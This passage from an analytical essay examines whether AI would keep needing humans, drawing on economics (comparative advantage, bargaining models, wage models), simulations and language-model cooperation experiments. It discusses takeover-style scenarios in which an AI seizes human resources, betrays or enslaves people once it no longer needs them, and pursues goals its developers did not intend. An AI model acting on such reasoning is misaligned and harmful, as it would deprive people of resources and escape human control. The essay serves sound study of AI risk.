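Lo and Zhao then add the size of the human population. They assume that helpful AI activity speeds up population growth, that self-directed activity slows it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant. This lets them calculate how much help people need to survive, which may be more than selection favours.

In the earlier example, people judge correctly nine times in ten and a family can supply a tenth of its own repairs. The formula then gives a helpful share of 26 per cent. If people needed a third of AI activity to be helpful, their numbers would eventually fall towards zero, even though about a quarter of AI activity would still be helpful. This assumes that AI can outgrow the human population without human repairs.

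Luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao simulated a case in which a larger human population could carry out more repairs, and ran it 1,000 times from the same starting point, each time with a random sequence of failures. In 52 per cent of the runs, people secured enough help within ten human generations to keep their population growing. In the two runs they describe, people did well when AI suffered five failures in the first human generation and badly when it suffered one. The failures held AI back while the human population grew and its repairs became more valuable.

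An AI population that cannot restore itself at all is much less dangerous. If it drives human numbers down, it loses the people who repair it and shrinks as its systems fail, which gives people a chance to recover. AI Impacts, a research group, had earlier similarly argued that an AI which killed everyone would also destroy itself, because people ran the power plants. Complete dependence may therefore protect humanity from extinction. It protects individuals much less, because a population can survive while many of its members are badly treated.

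All these results depend on assumptions. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions and say the quantities behind them are hard to estimate. They also assume that copies in a family act independently. If all the copies did the same thing in each cycle, a family could not spread its risk by mixing, and selection would generally favour always helping or never helping.

Chakraborty (2026) is more hopeful in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. In the paper's simulations, people and AI reach a stable and mutually beneficial relationship under suitable governance, while too little or too much governance can lead to domination or stunted development. But Chakraborty builds governance into the model as a stabilising force. Lo and Zhao ask whether anyone would keep supporting it, which seems the harder problem.

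Even when helping spreads, it is not trustworthiness in Hardin's sense, because Lo and Zhao's copies act from fixed habits rather than motives. Habits can outlast the need that produced them. In three simulated cases where people had stopped controlling which systems were copied, the AI population took a median of 600 to 2,200 cycles, depending on the case, to come close to its new level of helpfulness. An AI that understood its own situation could change much sooner, and Lo and Zhao accept that more capable systems might adapt deliberately.

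### Do language models respond to a continuing relationship?

In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether current models behave better when they expect to meet a partner again, using 21 versions of seven small open models. They gave each model the same record of past play and asked for one decision. In one condition, they told the model that this was the last round. In the other, they told it that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, that its choices would be visible later, and that it should aim for the most points in the long run. The table gives the average percentage of cooperative choices in four of the seven games.

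| Game | Last round | 99% chance of another |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back from a shared resource | 43.9 | 59.0 |
| Contributing to a common pool | 73.7 | 73.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with donations | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| Trust game | 73.9 | 75.4 |

Only the shared-resource game showed a large rise. The rise was greatest, about 25 points, in the models with the most training on human preferences or rewards. In the trust game, which is closest to Hardin's subject, the prospect of further rounds made almost no difference on average. The two conditions differed in several ways, so even the large rise may not be due to the expected future alone.

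More surprisingly, the models contributed to the common pool about 74 per cent of the time in the last round, when a player who cares only about points should contribute nothing. They had been told that no more rounds would follow, so much of their cooperation cannot have come from a stake in the future. People also cooperate when they play the trust game once with a stranger.

Liu and colleagues also had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds. One of these games comes close to testing an outside option. Players could join a group project, which paid off if enough others joined, or take a smaller but certain payment. As the advantage of a successful project over the certain payment fell from 40 per cent to 5 per cent, the rate at which the most heavily trained models joined fell from 85 to 76 per cent. Models without that training stayed at about 87 per cent. So the trained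 models did respond to having less to gain from one another, but they did so by opting out more often, which is less of a worry than betrayal.

When the researchers let models see the last forty rounds instead of the last two, cooperation fell by about 11 points in the most heavily trained versions and by about 1 point in the untrained ones. Hardin thought that repeated dealings let people learn whom to trust, but Liu and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned mainly from each other's lapses.

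Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared cooperation with fixed and changing partners over 100 rounds. In the human experiment they used as a benchmark, people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners, much as Hardin would expect. Most of the five small open models did not show this pattern. Qwen always cooperated, Gemma fell only from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing partners, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). The study is limited because it included no statistical tests and used a program without memory to simulate the changing partners.

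Larger commercial models have differed more sharply. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments with a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance that a match would end after each round. At 75 per cent, the weight d in the earlier arithmetic is at most 0.25, and B's stake falls from 72 to less than 3. Google's Gemini stopped cooperating altogether, as that arithmetic predicts. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the chance of a match ending rose, and at 75 per cent it always cooperated.

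None of these experiments gave a model the chance to harm a person it had stopped needing, but the difference between Gemini and OpenAI's model is still relevant to that case. Gemini's cooperation depended on what it could gain from future dealings with its partner, so the partner could count on it only while there was something to gain. OpenAI's model had some other basis for cooperating, which might remain after it stopped needing its partner. That basis could have been anything from a trained concern for others to a habit that would break if the game were worded differently.

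## Does comparative advantage mean an AI will always gain from people?

Some economists think an AI would always have a reason to deal with people, even if it did everything better than we do. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle the English economist David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain trade between countries. If they are right, the AI would always gain something from us, and its interest in that gain would provide a basis for Hardin's kind of trust.

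### Ricardo's principle

Suppose an hour of AI computing can make 1,000 units of good A or 100 units of good B, while an hour of human work can make one unit of either. The AI is better at making both, but its lead is much larger in A.

The AI takes a hundredth of an hour to make one unit of B, and it could have made 10 units of A in that time. A person who makes one unit of B gives up only 1 unit of A. Her opportunity cost, which is what she gives up to make B, is lower than the AI's, so she has a comparative advantage in B even though she makes it a hundred times more slowly.

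Both gain if she makes B and sells it to the AI for between 1 and 10 A. At a price of 4 A, she ends the hour with four times as much A as she could have made alone. The AI pays 4 A for something that would have cost it 10 A to make, so it saves 6 A. Below 1 A, she would do better to make A for herself, and above 10 A, the AI would make its own B.

If the AI became a thousand times faster at making both goods, it would still gain from trade. It would still give up 10 A to make each unit of B, so the same range of prices would suit both sides. The gain disappears only when the two opportunity costs are equal, but it can be tiny. An hour of the person's work saves the original AI at most 36 seconds of computing, and the faster one less than a twentieth of a second.

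### The cost of keeping a person alive

Ricardo's countries would exist whether or not they traded, but a person needs food, land and energy to stay alive. Suppose the resources that keep her alive for one hour could instead run the AI for 0.02 hours. In that time the AI would make 20 A, or 2 B. In her hour she makes 1 B, which is worth at most 10 A to the AI. Anyone who controls those resources and wants only A and B loses at least 10 A an hour by using them to keep her alive.

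Ricardo's principle still holds. Her opportunity cost is lower than the AI's, so if both of them will be around anyway, they still do better by trading. But she can earn at most 10 A an hour, and the AI's owner would pay up to 20 A for the resources she needs to live for that hour. She could support herself only if the resources she needs for each hour could run the AI for no more than 0.01 hours.

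*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to a more hopeful essay, argues more generally that comparative advantage implies some human work will stay valuable but does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. Ricardo himself came to fear that machinery could injure the working class and leave part of the population redundant.

### Smith on scarce computing

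The example assumes that someone can turn a person's food, land and energy into more computing. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) thought this might be too hard. He granted that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid work, much of it like their current work. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that most readers had taken this as a promise rather than a possibility.

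His argument rests on the fact that AI needs computing power, while human brains and muscles do not. However fast companies build data centres, the world has only so much computing power at any one time, and someone has to decide what to use it for.

Smith gives the example of a medical appointment. In an hour, a certain amount of computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work, while a human doctor can do only $200 worth. But the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the patient to the human doctor, who has no other work that valuable.

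Many readers objected that computing will become extremely cheap. Smith replied that this would not matter, however abundant computing became. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, which makes the best uses of AI more valuable. Society then gives up even more when it takes AI away from those uses to see patients. If average output per person reached $10 million a year, he thought, rich people would readily pay $2,000 to see a human doctor.

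Smith makes an exception for resources that people and AI both need. If energy were the only limit on AI, AI's owners might bid up energy prices until other people could not afford food. He mentions the view that cash crops worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century, and he accepts that competition for resources ruined working horses.

He had two reasons for thinking that people would escape this. The first was that chips are hard to make. According to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be holding computing back. The second was that governments would probably step in before people starved. By 2026 he was presenting the essay as a case for legal limits on data centres, so that they never take too much of the land and energy people need.

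In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman pressed Smith on the first reason. He asked why someone who cared only about output would feed and house people when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith answered that comparative advantage protects people only if something stops those resources from going to the factories instead. He said that whether anything would stop this in the long run depended on the technology.

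The two ended up agreeing that people would have plenty of work if nature limited the supply of AI, or if a law capped the energy going to data centres, though Newman did not expect nature to limit it seriously. They also agreed that governments could share out the wealth, for instance by nationalising natural resources, so that people would not need jobs. Without any such limit or sharing, a large part of the population might become destitute, but Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

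In May 2026, the economics website Econlib restated the hopeful case and looked to physics for such a limit. The gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible transistor gate is about 0.34 nanometres. That leaves room for roughly a 140-fold improvement, half the 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5. Smaller transistors alone therefore cannot sustain the recent pace. But Newman's question depends on how many chips the world can make, and a limit on transistor size does not cap that number.

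Smith's argument is strong for the next few years, while chips remain scarce. In the longer term, it depends on a bottleneck that those companies have every reason to remove. It also assumes that people own AI and receive the profits. Smith worried that AI might one day "successfully demand ownership of its own means of production", and people would most need to trust an AI that had done so.

### Tabarrok on work that AI cannot quite replace

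In *What About The Horses?*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) defended his earlier argument that AI able to do all human work would not make that work worthless. He first notes that machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet by his estimate workers still receive 50 to 60 per cent of all income, about the same share as they did then.

He explains this largely by how people spend the savings. When a machine makes a product cheaper, buyers spend part of what they save on things that need human work. Sometimes they buy so much more of the cheaper product that its makers need more workers. Printing, for example, automated the most laborious part of producing a book, but people bought so many more books that the number of authors rose sharply. Automation also leads firms to invest in more equipment, which makes each worker more productive, and it creates new jobs in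 building and supervising machines.

Tabarrok argues that something like the arrival of human-level AI has already happened to people with few skills. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and global communications brought them into competition with tens or hundreds of millions of people who were better at every task. Their incomes still rose, because a brilliant engineer who works on an assembly line has to give up engineering to do it.

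He also thinks that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, which is his main reply to those who compare us with horses. If people and AI are good at different things, each can specialise, and more AI makes human work more valuable. Chess programs have long beaten the best human players, but people still pay to watch grandmasters, so being better at a task may not be enough to replace someone.

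The historical record is impressive, but every machine in it left people with something that only they could do. The comparison with brilliant people is weaker. A new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train, needs as much food as anyone else, and wants haircuts and meals that less skilled people can provide. *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that AI labour never tires, and that its owners can copy it almost instantly and run it in many places at low extra cost.

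Demand for the human touch helps less than it seems to, because it is a human taste. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a discussion with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the problem that people who serve one another coffee also spend some of their money on machine-made goods. Machines do not want a human barista, so little of that money comes back, and the human economy might become a shrinking share of the whole economy. A preference for human chess grandmasters gives people a reason to need each other, but an AI would have that reason only if its makers had somehow given it the same preference or it depended on customers who have it.

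### What happens to wages when machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model wages as machines take over one task after another. The end point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. Machines can do every task below a certain level, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another.

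In this model, automation raises wages at first, because machines make some tasks cheap and plentiful, and the tasks that only people can do become more valuable. But as automation continues, fewer of those tasks remain, and eventually there are more workers than they need. Some people then have to do work that machines can also do, and they earn no more than it would cost to use a machine. Competition for jobs brings everyone else's wage down to the same level.

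Wages reach the machine's level before machines can do everything. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, each measured by the work it can do, this happens once machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, there is ten times as much capital as labour. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, but fall by about 85 per cent as that share rises from 83 to 91 per cent.

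Workers in such an economy would earn more than ever shortly before their wages collapsed, so high pay is poor evidence that the need for people will last. B's good record was likewise poor evidence of how B would behave later.

Korinek and Suh also let capital build up over time, which makes labour scarcer again and pushes wages back up. They simulated four paths:

| Path | How far automation goes | What happens to wages |
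|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year and never finish | They keep rising, roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task | They rise slightly, then collapse before the end |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but some always remain | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

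The two centuries Tabarrok describes look like the first path. It is still unclear whether there will always be tasks that only people can do. Smith thinks the model partly supports his view, since wages on the bad paths fall far but not to zero. He also notes that the good results depend on a few tasks never being automated. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies might deliberately reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge. With enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even if machines could do all the work.

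Even with an endless supply of human tasks, wages can fall if growth also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. The shortage limits how much capital people can usefully build, so labour is no longer the scarce input. In a version of the first path where 10 per cent of output goes to a fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years workers earn only what machines do.

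### A fair wage and no stake

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that enough computing can do any job and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow without it, and supplementary if it can. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live entertainment is probably supplementary. Under these assumptions, AI eventually takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Wages approach the value of the computing that could replace the worker.

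In the example with A and B, an hour of human work saves 0.001 hours of computing if the person makes A and 0.01 hours if she makes B, so she makes B. Her wage approaches the value of 0.01 hours of computing, which is 10 A, the top of the range that Ricardo's principle allows. A large AI economy uses more B than people can supply, so it makes some itself, giving up 10 A for each one. Competing buyers then bid the price of her B up to 10 A.

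Restrepo gives this explanation for why AI would not simply leave B to people. Textbook examples often have each country specialise completely, but Ricardo's principle does not require it. When one side is big enough, it makes both goods, and its costs determine the price.

A wage of 10 A is the most the person can hope for, but it leaves her with nothing to base trust on. The AI would lose nothing if she disappeared, because it is exactly as well off making its own B as buying hers. At a price of 4 A, the AI would lose 6 A an hour without her, but she would earn 6 A an hour less than at 10 A. Their total gain from trade is 9 A an hour, and each unit of it either raises her income or adds to what the AI would lose without her.

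Restrepo was writing about work and did not discuss trust, but he ends on a related point. He says that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the economy he describes, "we would not be missed".

Restrepo's model also only partly supports Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. As computing spreads, an extra unit of it becomes less valuable, until its value settles at a constant level and wages settle with it. The claim holds up better in a second version of the model, where AI also does scientific research. Better technology then makes each unit of computing more productive, and by Restrepo's formula each worker too, so wages can go on rising, though they still shrink towards nothing as a share of the economy. Restrepo cites very speculative estimates of how much computing might eventually exist, which would put the human share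 below a trillionth of a trillionth. The share would be small even if those estimates were far too high.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) describes a better outcome for workers. The wages of workers whom AI can replace may fall during the transition, but afterwards they settle at a constant fraction of the economy's output and rise with it. Workers whose skills complement AI gain throughout. In this model, however, producing AI still takes human labour, which probably explains much of the difference from Restrepo's result. If AI systems could maintain and expand themselves, as Cotra thinks they may within ten years, Restrepo's assumption would be closer to the truth.

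### Could people simply carry on without AI?

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as they did before. If markets are efficient, moving them there cannot increase total output, so they must already be producing at least that much where they are. Competitive employers pay workers what they produce, so their wages are at least as high as before AI.

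Restrepo acknowledges that this works only if labour and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. The person whose upkeep would be worth 20 A to the AI could not afford to retreat to such a zone. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published response to Restrepo's paper. They point out that his results hold only if AI can find substitutes for scarce materials, space and energy as well as for labour. He also compares full automation with none, whereas workers today would start from an economy that is already partly automated. Thompson and his colleagues add that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop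 paying workers the value of what they produce.

They do partly support Smith. Annual improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips used for AI have improved for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If computing becomes expensive to expand, people may remain cheaper for many tasks long after AI can do them.

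Restrepo also replies that people own the land and energy. If the AI economy bids up the price of land, a person who owns the field that feeds her can keep farming it or rent it out at a profit. Someone who owns only her labour can do neither. Ownership protects the landowner only if the AI economy cannot take her field.

### Trade compared with seizure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Ricardo's law does not guarantee peaceful trade. Europeans who reached the Americas could have gained by trading with the people who lived there and leaving them their land, but those people's labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. Similarly, he argues, human labour may not be worth more to a superintelligent AI than the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

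Ricardo compared trading with not trading, so the worst outcome for either side was being left alone. But an AI could also take a person's resources by force. In the example, the AI gains at most 9 A an hour from trade, and only if it gives the person the least she would accept. Taking the resources that keep her alive would bring it 20 A an hour, so it does better by taking them unless it would lose more than 11 A an hour by using force.

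Patience does not help, because a patient AI would care more about both the future trade it would lose and the future use of what it had taken.

The AI could instead leave her alive and take the B she makes without paying her. It would still gain most by having her make B, just as a slave owner would gain most by giving each slave the work in which that slave had a comparative advantage. So Ricardo's reasoning can explain who does what under slavery as well as under free trade, but it has nothing to do with who gets the proceeds. When her upkeep takes 20 A an hour, even enslaving her would leave the AI worse off.

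Powerful countries today mostly buy what they want from weak ones, partly because war is expensive, occupied populations resist, other governments object, and many people think conquest is wrong. These are good reasons to expect peace between countries, but none of them follows from comparative advantage. Anyone who uses them to defend the optimistic view would have to show that an AI would also be subject to leverage, law or conscience.

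### Slow partners and replaceable ones

Seth Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, describe Restrepo's paper as a possible formal version of an argument about ants. The argument is that an AGI may be to us as we are to ants, but its time is valuable, so it might still gain from trading with us. To trade with ants, though, we would have to explain to them what we wanted, and Ricardo's simple example leaves out that effort.

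In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman argues that an AI could often finish a job in less time than it would take to tell a person what to do. The AI would also have to find the right person and agree on a price. In the example, an hour of human work saves the AI at most 36 seconds of computing. If finding, instructing and checking the person takes longer than that, the AI loses from the trade at any price.

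Smith's point about opportunity cost does not make the trade worthwhile, because the AI has to spend its own time supervising the work. The more valuable that time becomes, the more the AI gives up by supervising. A cheaper AI system could help by supervising instead, but a system that understands the work well enough to supervise it might also be able to do the work itself.

Newman's essay raises a related problem about quality. People use materials and equipment as well as time, and an AI might get more out of the same inputs. If each unit of B required materials worth 50 A, and the person spoiled one attempt in five, she would waste materials worth an average of 10 A an hour, which would cancel everything the AI could gain from her work. Where mistakes can hurt someone, as in surgery or driving, customers may not want a human worker at any price.

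Ricardo's example also has a fixed set of producers, England and Portugal, but a company can build better machines. Suppose engineers design a simple device that can make 2 B or 1 A an hour, so making each B means forgoing only half an A. With enough of these devices, a B could trade for less than 1 A. The person would then do better to make A, and she would get 1 A for an hour's work instead of 4. She is no worse off than she would be on her own, provided she still has what she needs to live and work on her own.

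People can respond by learning to do other work, as they often have. But Smith himself worried that the best work for people might change faster than they could retrain. He imagined AI taking over medicine for ten years, then leaving it for more valuable work after the medical schools had declined. Restrepo finds that the speed of the change depends on what limits AI. Wages adjust gradually if computing is scarce, but if computing is plentiful and AI lacks only a method for doing a task, wages for that skill can drop suddenly when someone finds one.

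### What the principle proves

Contrary to a common argument, an AI that is better than people at everything could still gain from trading with them. Suppose both sides will exist whatever happens, neither can rob or coerce the other, and transaction costs are low. By Ricardo's principle, if their opportunity costs differ, there is a price at which both do better than they would alone, however far ahead the AI gets.

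The principle does not make the AI's gain large enough to keep it honest. At a price of 4 A, the AI gains 6 A from each hour of the person's work. If it gives each hour 0.9 times the weight of the hour before, as B did in the earlier arithmetic, its future trade with her is worth 0.9 × 6 / 0.1, or 54 A. It would have reason to betray her for anything worth more than 54 A, an amount it can make by itself in a little over three minutes.

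## How much must an AI need people for exchange to protect them?

An AI might gain from dealing with people, as Ricardo's principle allows, and still leave them worse off than they are now. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), Aydin Mohseni works out how large the AI's gain would have to be to prevent this.

In a preprint, Mohseni models people and AI as two parties dividing a single stock of resources. The model applies as long as each party's conduct affects the other and the division depends on what would happen if they stopped cooperating, even if they never formally negotiate.

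### Dividing the resources

People get a share x of the resources, and the AI uses the remaining 1 − x to pursue some goal of its own. People need a certain minimum to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get at least that much, the AI produces κ units of whatever it wants from each unit of its resources; otherwise it produces only θκ.

The number θ measures the AI's independence from people. At θ = 0, the AI can produce nothing without them. At θ = 0.7, it loses 30 per cent of its output per unit of resources when people stop cooperating, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing.

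In Mohseni's calculations, people's payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources they hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. As x grows, the payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off, because the first farms and power stations do more for people than the last ones. Before AI, people held all the resources (x = 1) and s was 1, so their baseline payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63.

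AI raises s, the productivity of resources in human hands. If it makes those resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

### How much the AI will give up

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people and gives them resources only in exchange for what they supply. If it kept all the resources but had no human cooperation, it would produce θκ. If it gives people a share x large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). It therefore gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ.

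The quantity 1 − θ is the fraction of the AI's output that human cooperation adds, so the AI will give people at most that fraction of the resources. People need more than 1/s to be better off than before. A deal that benefits both sides is therefore possible only if:

1/s < 1 − θ

The table applies this condition to several values of s, assuming that the minimum payment that keeps people working is smaller than the share they need.

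| Productivity in human hands (s) | Share people need | Exchange can work while independence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At full independence, exchange never works, because people add nothing and the AI loses by leaving them any resources at all.

The AI's capability, κ, does not appear in the condition. An AI that became a thousand times more capable would gain a thousand times as much from human cooperation, but it would also produce a thousand times as much alone. Greater capability hurts people in this part of the model only if it also makes the AI more independent.

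The model also gives the size of the AI's stake in people, meaning what it would lose if the relationship ended. In the earlier notation, r is κ(1 − x) and w is κθ, so the stake is κ(1 − θ − x). At s = 5 and θ = 0.7, people need a share of at least 0.2, and the AI will give up at most 0.3. If people get 0.25, the AI would lose 5 per cent of its full output if the relationship ended. If they get the whole 0.3, it would lose nothing, as when the person in the trading example earned the full 10 A.

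### A voluntary bargain can leave people worse off

Suppose a supermarket opens next to a small grocer's shop and offers the grocer a job. Her shop will fail whether or not she accepts, so she takes the job freely. She may still earn less than she did before the supermarket came, because its offer only has to be better than unemployment.

People bargaining with an AI could be in the same position. Their disagreement point is what they would have if bargaining failed, which may be less than they had before AI. Mohseni writes δ for the fraction of their pre-AI payoff they would lose. The AI could cause this loss by fighting people, or simply by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

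If s = 5 and θ = 0.7, as before, and people would lose half their pre-AI payoff without a deal, they would do better to accept any share above about 0.08 than to hold out. At a share of 0.1, they get about 62 per cent of their pre-AI payoff, compared with 50 per cent without a deal. The AI produces 90 per cent of its full output, compared with 70 per cent without a deal. Both sides gain by agreeing and nobody has used force, but people are much worse off than before AI.

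The pre-AI baseline is the standard implied by the hope that people will benefit from AI because it needs them. Mohseni doesn't claim that it is the right standard of fairness, and someone who thought people deserved a share of what AI adds would ask for more.

### Bargaining power

Many bargains would satisfy both sides when 1 − θ is well above 1/s. Mohseni predicts which one they reach using a standard solution devised by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. The AI's gain has a weight of p, its bargaining power, and people's gain has a weight of 1 − p. Bargaining power stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to an offer.

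At s = 5, with θ and δ both at 0.5, equal bargaining power gives people a share of about 0.24, which makes them 11 per cent better off than before AI. If p rises to 0.9 while the AI depends on people just as much, their share falls to about 0.11, which makes them 31 per cent worse off than before AI.

With the same values of s and δ, people fall below the baseline once the AI's bargaining power passes these levels:

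| Independence (θ) | Bargaining power at which people fall below the baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 or more | They are never above it |

So even an AI that couldn't produce anything on its own might leave people with less than they had before. As p approaches 1, people get the larger of their disagreement payoff and the payoff from the minimum that keeps them working.

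That minimum could protect people if it were high enough. An AI that needed healthy, educated people living in stable societies would have to pay for health, education and stability. If these cost more than a share of 1/s, people would stay above the baseline however hard the AI bargained. An AI that needed only simple labour could pay much less.

Mohseni also tried more than 16,000 combinations of values. A mutually beneficial deal was possible in 62 per cent of them, but if the AI did not care about people at all, the bargain the two sides reached benefited people in only 37 per cent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities. The upper limit of 1 − θ is firmer because it does not depend on how the two sides bargain.

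### Competition can help people or hurt them

Suppose several AIs bid to work with people, who can work with only one of them. Each AI raises its offer until people's share reaches 1 − θ, at which point winning is no better than losing. Competition can therefore cancel an AI's bargaining advantage, but it cannot get people more than their cooperation adds. At s = 5 and θ = 0.9, even the highest offer would be only half of what people need.

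AIs may also never bid against one another. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or systems that one company runs, may bargain as a single party.

Competition among people has the opposite effect. Suppose two towns can each supply an input that an AI cannot do without, and the AI needs only one supplier. If one town asks for more than its disagreement payoff (what it would have without a deal), the other can ask for slightly less and win the contract. Even if θ is 0, the towns keep undercutting each other until neither asks for more than its disagreement payoff, which is below the baseline.

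An AI could thus depend completely on humanity without having a stake in any particular supplier. The two towns would do better if they acted together, as in the trade unions Emerson described, because suppliers have leverage when nobody can undercut them.

Control of computer chips might put some people in this position. Mohseni considers an elite of 5 per cent of the population that controls what an AI needs, while the rest do not. The elite stays above the baseline until θ, the AI's level of independence, passes 0.92, even if the AI does not care about anyone. When θ is 0.5, the others already need a good deal of care from the AI to do the same. Much of this gap comes from assuming that the others bargain less effectively and would lose more if bargaining failed. If they matched the elite in both respects, they would need no care when θ is 0.5.

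Proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres could therefore keep some human leverage over it. But the governments or companies in control would hold that leverage, and other people would depend on how those governments or companies treated them.

### If AI remains a tool

Mohseni's model gives the AI a goal of its own, which some researchers think is a mistake. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects AI to remain a tool for scientists for a long time. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun compares scientists using AI to professors supervising doctoral students. He says the systems may be better than the scientists at research, but "we will still be their boss". *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* (Shibu, 2025) reports that LeCun expects people to control even superintelligent AI.

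LeCun's strongest argument is that intelligence is separate from the desire to dominate. In remarks reported by the technology news site The Decoder, he pointed out that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become its boss. People compete for status because they have an urge to, and engineers need not build that urge into a machine.

LeCun is right that being good at solving problems does not imply wanting power. But an AI could compete with people for resources without wanting to dominate them, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computing power. Mohseni cites experiments in which AI systems acted as if they had goals that their developers did not intend. Whether AI stays a tool therefore depends on how well engineers can control its goals, which LeCun's comparison with companies doesn't show.

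If LeCun is right, Mohseni's second party becomes the people who control the AI, and θ measures how well they and their machines can manage without everyone else. An employer who needs no employees, or a ruler who needs no soldiers, would have an outside option that no employer or ruler has had before. The public would then have to ask how much these people, rather than the AI, need everyone else.

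### Institutions that no longer need citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of leverage without any AI or person setting out to take it. People influence governments and markets openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

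In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and consumers get most of their money by working. People mostly work to supply other people. If AI does the work, the income may go elsewhere, along with the power to decide what the economy makes. A company that keeps people in charge for their own sake may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fear falling behind its rivals. Young people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make AI necessary sooner.

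The state depends on people for soldiers, police and tax revenue. A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot harm their families and communities too much, and the soldiers may refuse an order. AI could replace the soldiers and help the government stop protests before they grow. If the government also drew most of its revenue from AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

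Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get even food and energy, from relative disempowerment, in which they may be much richer than before AI but have less and less say in what happens. Rising incomes therefore would not show that people still had enough leverage to protect themselves.

Redistribution could keep incomes up, as Smith and Newman agreed. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would make citizens depend on the state when it no longer needed their taxes. Someone living on a state pension is in a similar position, though the government still needs their working relatives and fellow voters.

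In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine compare this prospect to the resource curse, in which many countries rich in oil or minerals have poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies. They argue that governments and companies look after people mainly because people bring in money or could threaten their hold on power. A government funded by oil gets little of its money from educating its people, and the same would be true of a government funded by AI. But oil eventually runs out, so oil states have a reason to develop other industries, which a government funded by AI would not have.

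Drago and Laine use this argument against the hope that humans will always do some jobs. Most parents would probably still want a human teacher for their children. But the government would no longer gain future taxpayers by paying for schools, and parents without an income could not pay either.

Oil states give mixed support to the comparison. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources from 1995 to 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Neither government needed its people for most of its income, so need cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending to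 its rulers' fear of revolt.

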